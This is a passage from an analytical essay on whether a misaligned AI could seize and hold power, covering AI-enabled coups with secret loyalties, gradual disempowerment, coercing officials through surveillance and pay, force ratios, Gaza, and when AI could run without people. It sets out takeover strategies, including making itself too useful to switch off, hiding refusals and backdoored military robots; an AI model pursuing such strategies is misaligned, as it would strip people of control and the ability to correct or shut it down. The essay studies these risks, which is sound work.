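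An AI that controlled communications could interfere at this point without forging orders. Cutting commanders off from each other for a day might be enough, since that would help whoever is already in the capital. But the AI would still need somebody to supply the four battalions.

Forethought describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Armed forces could replace soldiers with robots that obey one leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that military robots passed their safety tests and later carried out a coup. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that designs weapons, plans strategy and breaks into computers, including those that control an army's existing robots. All three need AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought wrote, and the first two also need governments or armies to deploy it in important roles.

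The plotters in Forethought's report are mostly people, such as heads of state, generals and the heads of AI companies. They might not know that their AI was misaligned and had goals of its own. Forethought expects that a coup by such plotters could succeed until the AI systems took power for themselves. A misaligned AI might therefore benefit from helping an ambitious politician, who would have the lawful claim to office and the supporters that the AI lacked.

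A coup also gives control of only one state. Forethought argues that whoever seized the country leading in AI development might go on to dominate the others. Dominating other countries would be a second step with its own obstacles, and foreign armies would have no reason to take orders from the new government in Washington or Beijing.

### Handing over control without a seizure

People might also transfer power to AI without a coup or a threat. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that states need their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, which gives people influence even where they can't vote. The paper uses states that rely on oil revenue as an example of what happens when this need is weaker. These states can tax their citizens less, buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and give less attention to everyone else.

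A government that relies on human soldiers and police risks a mutiny if it badly harms the population it recruits them from, and individual soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both checks as governments automate surveillance, policing and warfare. Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate. Rival states would be doing the same, machines would cost less than clerks, and leaders would like officials who never took bribes or built their own following.

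"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever and still hold elections, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities or basic freedom from institutions that no longer need them. Trying to keep people from losing influence in one area may speed up their loss of influence in another. For example, if a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

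*Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a series by individual staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies a similar argument to one powerful AI. Its example is two investment firms with equally good AI traders. One has a team that checks every recommendation, while the other follows them unchecked and makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI is better than human traders, the careful firm loses. Across the economy, the AI with the best results would be running important systems before anyone had a reason to fear it.

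Switching the AI off later would then do too much harm, and people would disagree about the danger. The essay gives the example of a hospital that saves a hundred patients a week, adopts AI and saves two hundred. Removing the AI would then mean a hundred avoidable deaths a week, even though the hospital would be saving as many patients as it did before. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the risk to life, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

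This is a good argument that people would be slow to disconnect a useful AI, but it doesn't show that the AI could rule them. A hospital that cannot manage without its diagnostic system will keep the system running, but it won't arrest the system's critics or build it a power station. Dependence protects an AI from being switched off. To gain more than that, the AI would have to use its position to change what people did, in steps small enough that they kept trusting it or didn't notice. The Edison case also concerns only a gesture of respect, whereas governments have closed schools, borders and whole industries when they thought many people would otherwise die.

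*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The assumption matters because most people would notice losing their jobs before they lost their votes. In the years between, they could elect governments that taxed, restricted or banned the machines. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies and states would use their growing resources to oppose such limits, and that countries that held back would fall behind. The outcome probably depends on how quickly automation comes and whether the largest countries can agree on limits.

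A gradual transfer of power to AI changes who holds territory more than indirect rule does. At first, human police and engineers follow AI advice. In the version that Kulveit and colleagues fear most, machines eventually do the policing. An AI in charge of those machines would hold territory in the ordinary sense, after people had put it in that position.

### When officials stop obeying

Until that point, all these routes depend on human officials, who have often stopped obeying, sometimes within hours. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the special forces supposed to storm the Russian parliament did not attack, and the coup failed on its third day. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, many of whom moved slowly and avoided using force. The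 190 members who had got inside voted to end martial law, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after declaring it. In February 1946 thousands of sailors in the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. British commanders became less sure that Indian troops would go on suppressing the independence movement, and Britain left India the following year.

In Moscow and Seoul, soldiers were ordered to use force against their own people. The men giving the orders might not have been in charge a week later, so the soldiers could reasonably fear being tried for obeying. Routine orders rarely put anyone in this position, which is why tax offices usually keep working under almost any regime.

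An AI would have two advantages over a human ruler. It could watch far more officials at once, through their phones, messages and bank records, and it could pay each of them reliably. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this might help. Suppose that disobeying is worth two years' salary to an official, perhaps because he hates the order. If the AI notices, it can freeze accounts that are worth one year's salary to him. It can also order his arrest, which would cost him the equivalent of ten years' salary, but only if some other official carries it out. Let *p* be the chance that the AI notices and *q* the chance that someone makes the arrest. He obeys if

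*p* × (1 + 10*q*) > 2.

If the AI notices 30% of disobedience, the official obeys only if he thinks the chance of arrest after discovery is above 57%. If it notices everything, that threshold falls to 10%. Perfect surveillance would therefore let an AI rule with far fewer loyal policemen than any dictator has needed, though it would still need some. The threshold is higher for orders the official hates more. If disobeying is worth six years' salary to him, perhaps because the AI has told him to help disarm his own country, he obeys only if he thinks the chance of arrest is above 50%, even when the AI sees everything.

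As with the 100 battalions, an official's risk of arrest for refusing an order depends on what other officials do, and they are all making the same calculation. As long as everyone expects the police to obey, it makes sense to obey, and the police obey for the same reason. Once a few units refuse in public, everyone else expects less punishment for refusing, and obedience can collapse quickly. An AI could slow this down by hiding the refusals, as censors try to do.

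Money might reduce the need for police. In the same example, the AI might pay the official so well that losing its money would cost him three years' salary. He would then carry out the first order even if he was certain that nobody would arrest him, provided that the AI had more than a two-thirds chance of noticing disobedience. This is probably the strongest part of the case for indirect rule by an AI. However, the official must be able to spend the money, so shops, banks and landlords must keep accepting it, and a government that decided to resist could restore his account or pay him in something else.

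Watching officials also doesn't guarantee that they do the work well. An engineer can take a month over a repair that needs a day and give plausible reasons. British administrators in India had this problem because they relied for land and tax records on village accountants who had their own interests. An AI could catch much more of this by comparing meter readings, satellite photographs and invoices. It would have more difficulty checking a policeman's report that he had searched a house and found nobody.

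The officials would also have to consider their own future. Washington does not want to run the Venezuelan police, so Rodríguez can expect to remain useful as long as she cooperates. Forethought warns that AI could eventually replace even the people who had supported a coup, and officials who saw an AI ruler building robots could expect to become unnecessary. The AI could promise to keep them on, but they could not enforce the promise. Some would cooperate anyway, for the money or because they thought refusal was hopeless. Others might never learn that they were working for an AI. Secrecy would avoid this problem, but it would also limit what the AI could order, because an instruction to hand over the army would make people ask where it had come from.

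An AI would also have to deal with governments that refused to obey it from the start. Britain could move regiments from one Indian province to another, and the United States can send helicopters to Caracas, but an AI with no force of its own would have to use one obedient government against the rest, much as Britain used Punjabi recruits to help retake Delhi in 1857. Ruling one heavily armed state might be enough to frighten many others into obeying. The soldiers and police throughout such an empire would be human, though, and the AI would keep control only while most of them expected the others to obey.

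## What can forces on the ground do that threats cannot?

An AI with its own soldiers or police, human or mechanical, would not have to guess whether officials would carry out its orders. J. C. Wylie, an American admiral, thought the aim of war was some degree of control over the enemy. In his book *Military Strategy* (1967), he argued that the "ultimate determinant in war is the man on the scene with the gun". He did not think every war had to end in occupation, since control could be partial, indirect or non-military. But a strategist who wanted complete control would have to put an armed man on the spot, or convince people that one would certainly arrive.

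A threat works only if its target gives in, but a soldier at a pumping station can open the valve himself and stop anyone who tries to close it. He can also see whether the pump is broken or the engineer is stalling, though he can't make an unwilling engineer do good work.

People on the ground can also search. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list had two Iraqi nuclear sites on it. After the war, United Nations inspectors found more than twenty, although coalition aircraft had flown over Iraq for six weeks. Iraq let in the inspectors, who were not an occupying army, because it had lost the war and wanted an end to sanctions. Threats got them into the country, but finding the sites took people who could open doors and read documents. An AI that wanted to be sure nobody was building a rival would have a similar problem, since a hidden computer is easier to miss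 than a uranium plant.

### Why digital attacks do not conquer

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke, like Schelling, separates coercion from taking things by force. He uses "conquest" to mean capturing and controlling the inhabitants or resources of a place, and concludes that attacks over computer networks cannot conquer on their own and can seldom coerce.

Much of his case rests on how quickly people repair the damage from digital attacks, as the Ukrainian engineers did in 2015. He illustrates this with a hypothetical version of Pearl Harbor. In 1941 Japan wanted to cripple the American fleet for long enough to seize oil fields in South-East Asia and fortify its gains. If its bombs had disabled the ships for only hours, days or weeks, Japan would have enraged the United States and gained almost nothing, unless it used that time to invade the American mainland,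 which it could not do. He likens digital attacks to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared enemy trenches but still left the infantry to take them.

Digital attacks are also hard to use as threats. A government will doubt that a stranger can switch off its phone network until it sees some proof, and its engineers can learn from that proof what to fix. Gartzke calls such capabilities "use and lose". He contrasts them with stealth aircraft, which remained dangerous after the United States revealed them because other countries were slow to find a defence. If the attacker is anonymous, the government also won't know whom to surrender to.

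Gartzke was writing about states, whose hackers find weaknesses slowly. An AI that found them faster than people could repair them might exploit one to prove what it could do and keep the rest for later, so his argument about threats applies less well to an AI than his argument about conquest does. He also accepts that a digital attack could matter if it permanently weakened the enemy in some other way.

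A network attack can also capture machines that are already in place. A hijacked armed robot can guard a gate as well as one that the attacker built. This is an exception to the claim that software can't conquer, but the AI would still need a physical presence, which the captured machines would provide. How much it could hold would depend on how many such machines there were and whether their owners could still disable them.

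### How control brings information

A garrison usually gets more obedience from a village than bombers do, even though bombers can kill more people there. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), explains this with the "identification problem". In irregular wars, fighters hide among civilians, so a ruler needs their neighbours, who often know who the fighters are, to identify them.

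Suppose a town of 1,000 people contains ten resisters. A ruler with no informers shells it and kills 100 people at random. Everyone faced a 10% risk of death, whether they obeyed or not. If the resisters have tunnels that would halve the risk, joining them is safer than obeying. Now suppose a ruler with a garrison and a few informers arrests eight of the ten resisters and two innocent people by mistake. A resister's risk is 80%, and everyone else's is about 0.2%. The second ruler has punished a tenth as many people and given the rest a strong reason to obey. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is his.)

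Kalyvas calls the first method indiscriminate violence and the second selective violence. In an earlier article, *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, he argues that armed groups use indiscriminate violence because it takes far fewer resources, especially where they have little information, and that most eventually switch because the indiscriminate kind tends to backfire. Selective violence needs detailed information, and *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* treats denunciation by individuals as the most effective way to get it. It doesn't take many informers. The Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a hamlet that the government controlled.

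People rarely inform on someone who can kill them that night if the side they would be helping will be gone by then. In German-occupied Ukraine, many villages had no German garrison nearby, and the occasional patrol could not protect collaborators from the partisans. During the Greek civil war, a British attaché reported in 1949 that villagers in the Peloponnese were surly for the first few days after government troops arrived, but began to cooperate, particularly by giving information, when they realised that the troops meant to stay.

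Kalyvas gives seven reasons why control tends to produce collaboration. People fear the side in control, and that side can protect them from its enemies. If it stays long enough, joining its forces becomes the natural thing for young men to do, and it starts to look like the eventual winner. It can hand out land or other benefits, and it can register the inhabitants and notice strangers. Outsiders also begin to treat everyone there as belonging to that side and may attack the place, which pushes the inhabitants closer to the side in control.

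People can switch sides quickly when control of their area changes. The Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency, took over Peru's Ené Valley in 1988 and posted guards at the ways in and out, and the population joined it. When the army began to retake the valley in 1991, the same peasants joined militias to fight the insurgents. Refugee camps in South Vietnam were full of people who sympathised with the Vietcong, partly because the government had forced them from their homes. Most cooperated with the government anyway, because it ran the camps.

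Most of this evidence comes from individual cases, and cause and effect are hard to separate. Armed groups often settle where people already like them, as the RENAMO rebels did in part of northern Mozambique, where the local chief had quarrelled with the government. Kalyvas accepts that prior sympathies shape who controls a place at first, but argues that control matters more as a war goes on.

Research on bombardment partly supports him. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas found in 2011 that American bombing of South Vietnamese hamlets moved them towards Vietcong control. But Jason Lyall, studying Russian artillery fire on Chechen villages, found in 2009 that insurgent attacks fell afterwards by about a quarter compared with similar villages that Russia had not shelled. Lyall's result suggests that indiscriminate punishment isn't always self-defeating, but Russia also had tens of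 thousands of troops in Chechnya, so we can't infer from it how shelling would work alone.

For an AI, the theory matters most while a human government or army still competes with it, because a villager who has nobody else to turn to doesn't need much protection or persuasion. While such a rival exists, an AI that could only strike from a distance would be like the German patrols, able to punish a village but unable to protect the people there who helped it. Drones that stayed overhead day and night would do better, though they could not easily search a cellar.

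### How many would it take?

A force ratio is the number of soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), James Quinlivan argued that the number of troops needed to keep order depends mainly on the size of the population and only slightly on the number of guerrillas. Troops have to protect and watch everyone, because the guerrillas could be anywhere.

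He compared the ratio of security forces to population in past operations, and his arithmetic is correct. The United States had about 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 people, or 3.1 counting civilian staff. The American constabulary in occupied Germany had one man for every 450 Germans, or 2.2 per 1,000. In Punjab, India used 115,000 soldiers and police to control 20.2 million people during a Sikh insurgency, or 5.7 per 1,000. In Malaya in 1952, Britain had about 40,000 regular troops and 71,100 police and special constables for 5.5 million people, or 20 per 1,000. The ratio was the same in Northern Ireland, with 32,000 for 1.6 million people.

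A low ratio of forces to population works when people are already willing to obey. The Americans needed only 2.2 per 1,000 in Germany, where people had surrendered and largely accepted defeat. The United Nations had the same ratio in Cambodia in the early 1990s, but it had no presence outside the large towns and couldn't credibly coerce anyone.

Later writers turned the figure of 20 into a rule. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* credits Quinlivan with the rule, but his article only reports that two operations reached that figure. He wrote that his cases were "suggestive rather than definitive", and that having enough troops was necessary but not sufficient. John McGrath, in *Troop Density*, found that the rule rested on some questionable assumptions.

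Applying these ratios to the whole world, with a population of about 8.2 billion, gives the following totals.

| Force ratio per 1,000 | Where a force had it | Worldwide total |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Germany under the constabulary | 18 million |
| 3 | Ordinary American policing, with most civilian staff | 25 million |
| 5.7 | Punjab | 47 million |
| 20 | Malaya and Northern Ireland | 164 million |
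| 58 | Malaya, counting the part-time Home Guard | 478 million |

The world's armed forces have between 20 and 30 million people on active duty, so 164 million would be at least five times as many. Twenty-five million is close to the number of police the world already employs. An AI that got those police to obey would be ruling indirectly. The larger totals are for populations that resist.

These rough estimates assume every country needs the same ratio at once. Britain held India with far fewer soldiers because it could send them wherever people rebelled. At its ratio of six per 10,000 inhabitants, the world would need about 5 million soldiers. The estimates also treat one machine as equal to one person. A robot might replace several guards if it worked all day, or none if it couldn't climb stairs or talk to a frightened child. Finally, they assume the ruler supplies the whole force, though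 much of the force in Malaya was local.

Human soldiers also need time at home. Quinlivan calculated that if a third of an army is abroad on six-month tours, each soldier gets twelve months at home between tours. Keeping 164 million foreign troops in place on that schedule would take an army of nearly 500 million. Machines would not need home leave, though they would need charging and repair, and how fast factories could build them is a separate question.

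Researchers also disagree about what to count. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, analysed 83 conflicts since the Second World War and found that outcomes closely tracked the number of government troops per insurgent, with governments that had more than ten nearly always winning. Lebanon's civil war never involved more than 30,000 militia fighters at once, about 1% of the population. If 1% of humanity fought an AI, ten troops for each fighter would come to 820 million troops, or 82 million if only one person in a thousand fought.

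IDA, an American defence research institute, studied 41 counterinsurgencies and kept troops per inhabitant as its measure of force size. It estimated a 50% chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and 75% at 40, which would mean 131 million and 328 million troops worldwide. Steven Goode complained in *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* (2010) that understanding of the question had advanced little since Quinlivan. The totals above are therefore accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Holding a hostile world would probably take tens or hundreds of millions of soldiers or their mechanical equivalents, while a cooperative one could take a few million.

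### Gaza from outside, 2005 to 2023

Israel's treatment of the Gaza Strip is the longest recent attempt to control a hostile population from outside. Israel had withdrawn its soldiers and about 8,000 settlers by September 2005. The strip is about 40 kilometres long, and its population grew from around 1.4 million to more than 2 million over the next eighteen years.

Israel kept control of the airspace, the coastal waters and every land crossing except Rafah, on the border with Egypt. After the Islamist movement Hamas drove its rivals out of Gaza in June 2007, Israel and Egypt closed the borders to most people and goods. Israel could switch off the lines that supplied much of Gaza's electricity, decided how much fuel came in, and collected the taxes on imports. It also controlled the population registry, so Gazans needed its approval to get a recognised identity card. Its soldiers enforced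 a buffer zone on Gaza's side of the fence, and its navy limited how far out fishermen could go.

Israel watched Gaza with drones, and its intelligence services listened to phone calls there. In 2021 it finished a 65-kilometre barrier along the border, with radar, cameras, underground sensors to detect tunnels, and machine guns that soldiers could fire from a distant control room.

These controls achieved a lot. Gaza had no working airport or commercial seaport, and few of its people could leave. Israel could damage the economy when it chose and could kill senior commanders from the air, as it did in 2012 with Ahmed Jabari, the head of Hamas's armed wing. In most years Israel lost few soldiers there, and many Israelis thought the arrangement would last.

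But Israel could not choose who governed Gaza. Hamas ran the police, courts and schools, collected its own taxes, manufactured rockets and dug hundreds of kilometres of tunnels. Israel fought it in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021, and Hamas was still in power after each war. Israel had informers in Gaza, but Hamas hunted for them and executed some. In 2006 Palestinian fighters captured an Israeli soldier, Gilad Shalit, and held him in the strip for more than five years. Despite its aircraft and listening equipment, Israel did not manage to rescue him, and it got him back in 2011 by releasing 1,027 prisoners.

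On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets and used small drones to drop explosives on the cameras, communication towers and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border fence. Its fighters then broke through the fence in dozens of places, and several thousand people crossed. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Residents of some Israeli villages waited most of the day for the army, which had few troops nearby.

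Better sensors might not have prevented the attack. Israeli officers had obtained a Hamas plan for such an assault more than a year earlier and judged it beyond the group's abilities. An AI might not have made that mistake. But an earlier warning would have helped Israel mainly by giving it time to send soldiers to the fence, which an AI without forces could not do.

Gaza doesn't prove that a garrison would have worked better. Israel kept one there from 1967 to 2005 and still faced two major uprisings. After October 2023 it sent in tens of thousands of troops, who rescued only eight living hostages by force. Most of the others came home through negotiated exchanges. Having troops there made searches possible, but didn't make them succeed while Hamas still held the tunnels and could frighten anyone who knew where the hostages were.

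Israel also kept the ability to return. Its army was a few minutes' drive from the fence and entered several times in those eighteen years. Control from outside therefore depended partly on the threat of sending troops back in, much as Wylie had said.

### What the International Court of Justice decided

In July 2024 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, gave a non-binding advisory opinion on Israel's conduct in the Palestinian territories. What the judges said about Gaza was narrower than a common summary, which is that a country can occupy land without having soldiers there.

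According to Opinio Juris' *The Janus Face of Effective Control* (2024), the judges asked "whether and how" Israel's withdrawal from Gaza had affected its obligations under the law of occupation, which is a different question from whether Gaza was still occupied. They held that, in general, an occupier need not keep troops in a territory at all times. A state can meet the Hague Regulations' test for occupation if it can enforce its authority, including by making its physical presence felt within a reasonable time.

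The judges then looked at what Israel still controlled. Just Security's *A Synopsis of ICJ Finding Israel's Occupation of Palestinian Territory* lists taxes, the land, sea and air borders, and the movement of goods and people. *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* quotes the judges' conclusion that the withdrawal had "not entirely released" Israel from its obligations, which remained "commensurate with the degree of its effective control". Israel, which says its occupation of Gaza ended in 2005, therefore still had some of an occupier's duties there, though the opinion did not say it had all of them.

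The Atlantic Council's *Israel claims it is no longer occupying the Gaza Strip* reports an eleven-to-four vote in the opinion. That vote was on whether Israel's continued presence in the Palestinian territories as a whole was lawful, so it does not measure the judges' agreement about control from outside. A later opinion by the same court, on Israel's duties towards the UN and aid agencies, built on the finding about Gaza. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Obligations of Israel Advisory Opinion* describes the earlier situation as "a form of remote control".

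Opinio Juris criticises the judges for using "effective control" too loosely. It would keep the term for actual or potential control over all aspects of life and government, and use "key elements of authority" for control over only some of them. Under this distinction, an AI that held a territory's borders and electricity supply would have key elements of authority, but somebody else could still be collecting taxes and building weapons inside.

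The legal test gives little support to the idea that an AI could do without any force, because a state that can make its presence felt within a reasonable time has an army somewhere. An AI could meet the test with aircraft and robots in another country, and might not need many of them, but bank records and satellites alone would not be enough. The judges were deciding who owes duties to civilians, not whether control would last, so their finding that Israel kept authority over Gaza is compatible with the failure of that authority on 7 October.

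### Occupations often fail too

Occupying armies have not usually got what they wanted, which weakens the case for presence. The political scientist David Edelstein examined 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars in his 2004 article *Occupational Hazards*, and 26 since 1815 in a later book of the same name. He found more failures than successes. West Germany and Japan after 1945 were successes, but Edelstein attributes much of that to unusual circumstances, especially a shared fear of the Soviet Union.

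Edelstein finds that occupations generally need a long time to succeed, but that a long occupation provokes nationalist resistance, which can make it fail. The Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, a summary of his book, adds that when the occupier runs into difficulty, people at home grow discontented and press for withdrawal. Edelstein thinks occupiers do better when the occupied population accepts that it needs them, fears the same enemy and believes they will leave.

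An AI that had taken power for good could not promise to leave, which should make resistance worse. But it would also have no voters pressing it to withdraw. The United States left Afghanistan in 2021 because its leaders decided the war was no longer worth fighting, although the Taliban could not have forced it out. If human occupiers often fail because they lose the will to continue, their record makes occupation look harder than it would be for an AI.

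Edelstein counts only occupiers with no long-term claim to own the territory, so his sample also leaves out annexations, which include many of the closest parallels. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and faced tens of thousands of partisans there after 1944. It responded with troops, informers and mass deportations, deporting about 90,000 people in March 1949 alone. Organised resistance ended within a few years, and Moscow held the three countries until 1991. But annexation doesn't always work. Gartzke remarks that Britain occupied Scotland and Ireland for roughly the same time, with some success in Scotland and very little lasting effect in Ireland.

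### Could surveillance replace soldiers?

If a ruler needs neighbours mainly for what they know, cameras, phones and facial recognition software might replace them. Nobody would need to risk their life by informing. The resisters in the invented town of 1,000 might then be easy to identify without a garrison, and someone would only have to go in and arrest them.

Suppose half of a force of 20 per 1,000 residents watches people and the other half guards buildings and makes arrests. If machines did all the watching, the AI would need 10 per 1,000, or 82 million worldwide. With only 25 million, each guard would have to do more than three times as much work. They might manage this if they no longer had to patrol and could go straight to the right address.

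In the best-known experiment with mass surveillance, China hired more police in Xinjiang while filling the region with cameras, phone checks and software that flagged suspicious behaviour. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted roughly 100,000 security jobs that the region advertised in the year from August 2016, or about four for every 1,000 inhabitants, on top of the existing force. The new officers staffed checkpoints and thousands of small police stations. Surveillance also gave the state more people to question and detain, which took more officers' time. The technology was a decade less advanced than today's, and a ruler with narrower aims than China's might have hired fewer people. Still, nobody has yet shown that surveillance lets a ruler control a hostile population with a smaller force.

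People can also hide from surveillance by leaving their phones at home, passing messages by hand, and breaking cameras, as Hamas did at the Gaza fence. Cameras that nobody guards or repairs stop working one by one.

### An AI that does not want to govern

Kalyvas and Quinlivan both assume a ruler who wants a population to obey. An AI that bypassed people would only need them to stay away from its machines. The number of guards it needed would then depend on the number and size of its sites, and hardly at all on the 8.2 billion people elsewhere.

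Such an AI would still have reason to worry about what people were doing outside its sites. After 2005, Israel did not want to govern Gaza either, but it wanted to stop attacks from there, and it could not do so reliably without knowing what was happening inside. If people could still hurt the AI by making weapons or training a rival system, it would have to search for such projects or rely on human governments to do it. It could ignore what people did outside its sites once nobody could hurt it, but it would have to reach that position while people could still attack it.

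## Could an AI that holds no ground keep its own machines running and safe?

Even an AI that wanted only to be left alone would need chips to run on. Those chips sit in buildings that somebody owns, and people do most of the work that keeps the buildings running. If the AI held no ground, its suppliers could stop working for it, and anyone who could reach the machines could switch them off.

### What a data centre needs

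Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs constant power and constant cooling. Most large sites have diesel generators in case the grid fails, often with fuel for a day or two. A site that draws 100 megawatts would burn about 650,000 litres of diesel a day, roughly twenty road tankers' worth. Cooling failures do harm faster. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in London reached 40°C, cooling systems failed at data centres used by Google and Oracle, and both companies shut down machines to prevent damage.

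Computer parts fail often. Meta reported in 2024 that while it trained a large language model on 16,384 chips, faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, mostly because hardware had broken. Software restarted the training almost every time without human help, but a technician still had to replace the broken part.

Chips are the hardest part to replace. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the working life of the graphics processors that run AI at five to seven years. Their supply chain is among the most complicated ever, with a few key companies at each step and much of the know-how in engineers' heads. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The process also depends on very pure quartz, much of it from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane closed those mines for about two weeks in 2024.

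Losing the supply of new chips would not stop an AI at once. If a sixth of its chips failed each year, it would still have about half of them after four years. The table gives rough estimates for a large site.

| What the AI needs | Who provides it now | How long the AI could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Site technicians, often with a local water company | Minutes to hours |
| Electricity | Power station crews, grid operators, fuel drivers | A day or two, on generators |
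| Spare parts | Factories, couriers, technicians | Weeks or months, with fewer and fewer machines |
| New chips | A few companies, mainly in East Asia, Europe and the United States | Years, with fewer and fewer machines |

Most of these people, like the power station engineer described earlier, would have no reason to stop supplying a misaligned AI until they found out about it or it harmed them.

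### How soon might AI manage without people?

Ajeya Cotra, whose report on computing Karnofsky used for his estimate, now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly dropped dead. The AIs would have to run and repair the power supply and the buildings, and to keep growing they would also have to mine quartz, make chips and build new power stations. Whether they could do this depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If people still ran the power stations themselves, an AI that could have learned the job might struggle to build the robots for it in time.

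In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and could well come sooner. Lee, the journalist who doubted that an AI could build weapons factories in secret, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance it never happens.

Six years before the debate, Lee wrote that sidewalk delivery robots, which are wheeled boxes that carry food, seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a great deal, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects they were held back by the need for engineering work and human maintenance, and by thin profits, rather than by a missing technological breakthrough. Humanoid robots would also need hands as good as human ones and bodies that last for years. Once a prototype had all that, he would expect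 factories to need another ten to twenty years to make 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies.

Cotra thinks software is the main thing holding back humanoid robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of them, and better AI might make them useful. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year and 100 million in the fourteenth. But robots wear out. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn down. A million such robots would need 52 million factory repairs a year, so durability may matter as much as the rate of production.

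Lee and Cotra also disagree about how hard it would be to replace the knowledge of chip workers. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings one particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies have less incentive to automate the many obscure suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work, much as one kind of training taught AI to write essays, code and answer history questions at about the same time.

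Her ten-year forecast therefore depends heavily on general-purpose robots, and she accepts that today's humanoids are not very useful. She also thinks self-sufficiency might come without them, if a superintelligent AI designed tiny, perhaps partly biological machines that could copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but suspects it would take decades. They mostly agree that the things to watch over the next few years are how many humanoid robots companies build, how good the robots' hands are, and how much the robots cost to make and repair.

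In a later post, Planned Obsolescence points out that removing all the people would still stop production completely in every major sector. A combine harvester, for example, does nothing without a farmer. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can first produce anything in a sector by themselves, however badly. She thinks AI research is close to that point, and that the production of AI itself, from power stations to chips, will reach it later, as companies install enough robots. She expects people to have trouble telling when AI research gets there, because no company would hand its work to machines that could barely do it. If the same is true of chips and electricity, nobody, perhaps not even the AI, would know exactly when an AI could first survive without people.

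### The stage in between

Before AI is fully self-sufficient, it might do all the planning while robots do most of the physical work and people do the rest. Cotra asked Lee to imagine unskilled workers wearing head cameras and getting instructions from an AI through earpieces. She thinks a large AI population might get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people. In almost fully automated factories today, people still pick things up and put them down.

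Lee thought sustaining AI would take tens of millions of people, and later said he did not know whether the number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions. Work such as mining, logging and climbing telephone poles is spread over the whole world. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be in Chile to do the rest. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agreed.

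The number of human workers an AI needs affects how much it would have to control. At the ratio of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants that Britain reached in Malaya, a thousand unwilling workers would need 20 guards and could live in a single compound. Thirty million would need 600,000 guards, spread across every region with a mine or factory that the AI relied on. The workers would also need food, housing and doctors, which means more workers. Cotra argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep an AI going.

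An AI might not have to wait that long to gain power. Planned Obsolescence calls it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical work. They would have to rule those people in one of the ways already discussed, through threats, governments or forces on the ground. In the meantime, they could work towards self-sufficiency.

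### Killing people too early

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably destroy itself too, because it would lose its suppliers. The AI might believe it could work out how to do everything itself, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested.

People might notice if an AI practised first, because secretly running its own power grid or chip factory would be much easier to detect than lying about its goals. The AI could also try to persuade or enslave people with the right skills until it had learned from them, but those people live in many countries, and it would need all of the relevant ones to cooperate. One reader objected that the post overstates the obstacles and overlooks obvious partial solutions because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's point of view.

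A team at RAND, an American research institute, reached a similar requirement while studying human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They expected to find no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. They found that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but not impossible.

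The team listed four things an AI would have to do: aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people. The last is necessary because small groups would survive the collapse of society, and the AI could not act again to reach them if it had shut down along with the power stations.

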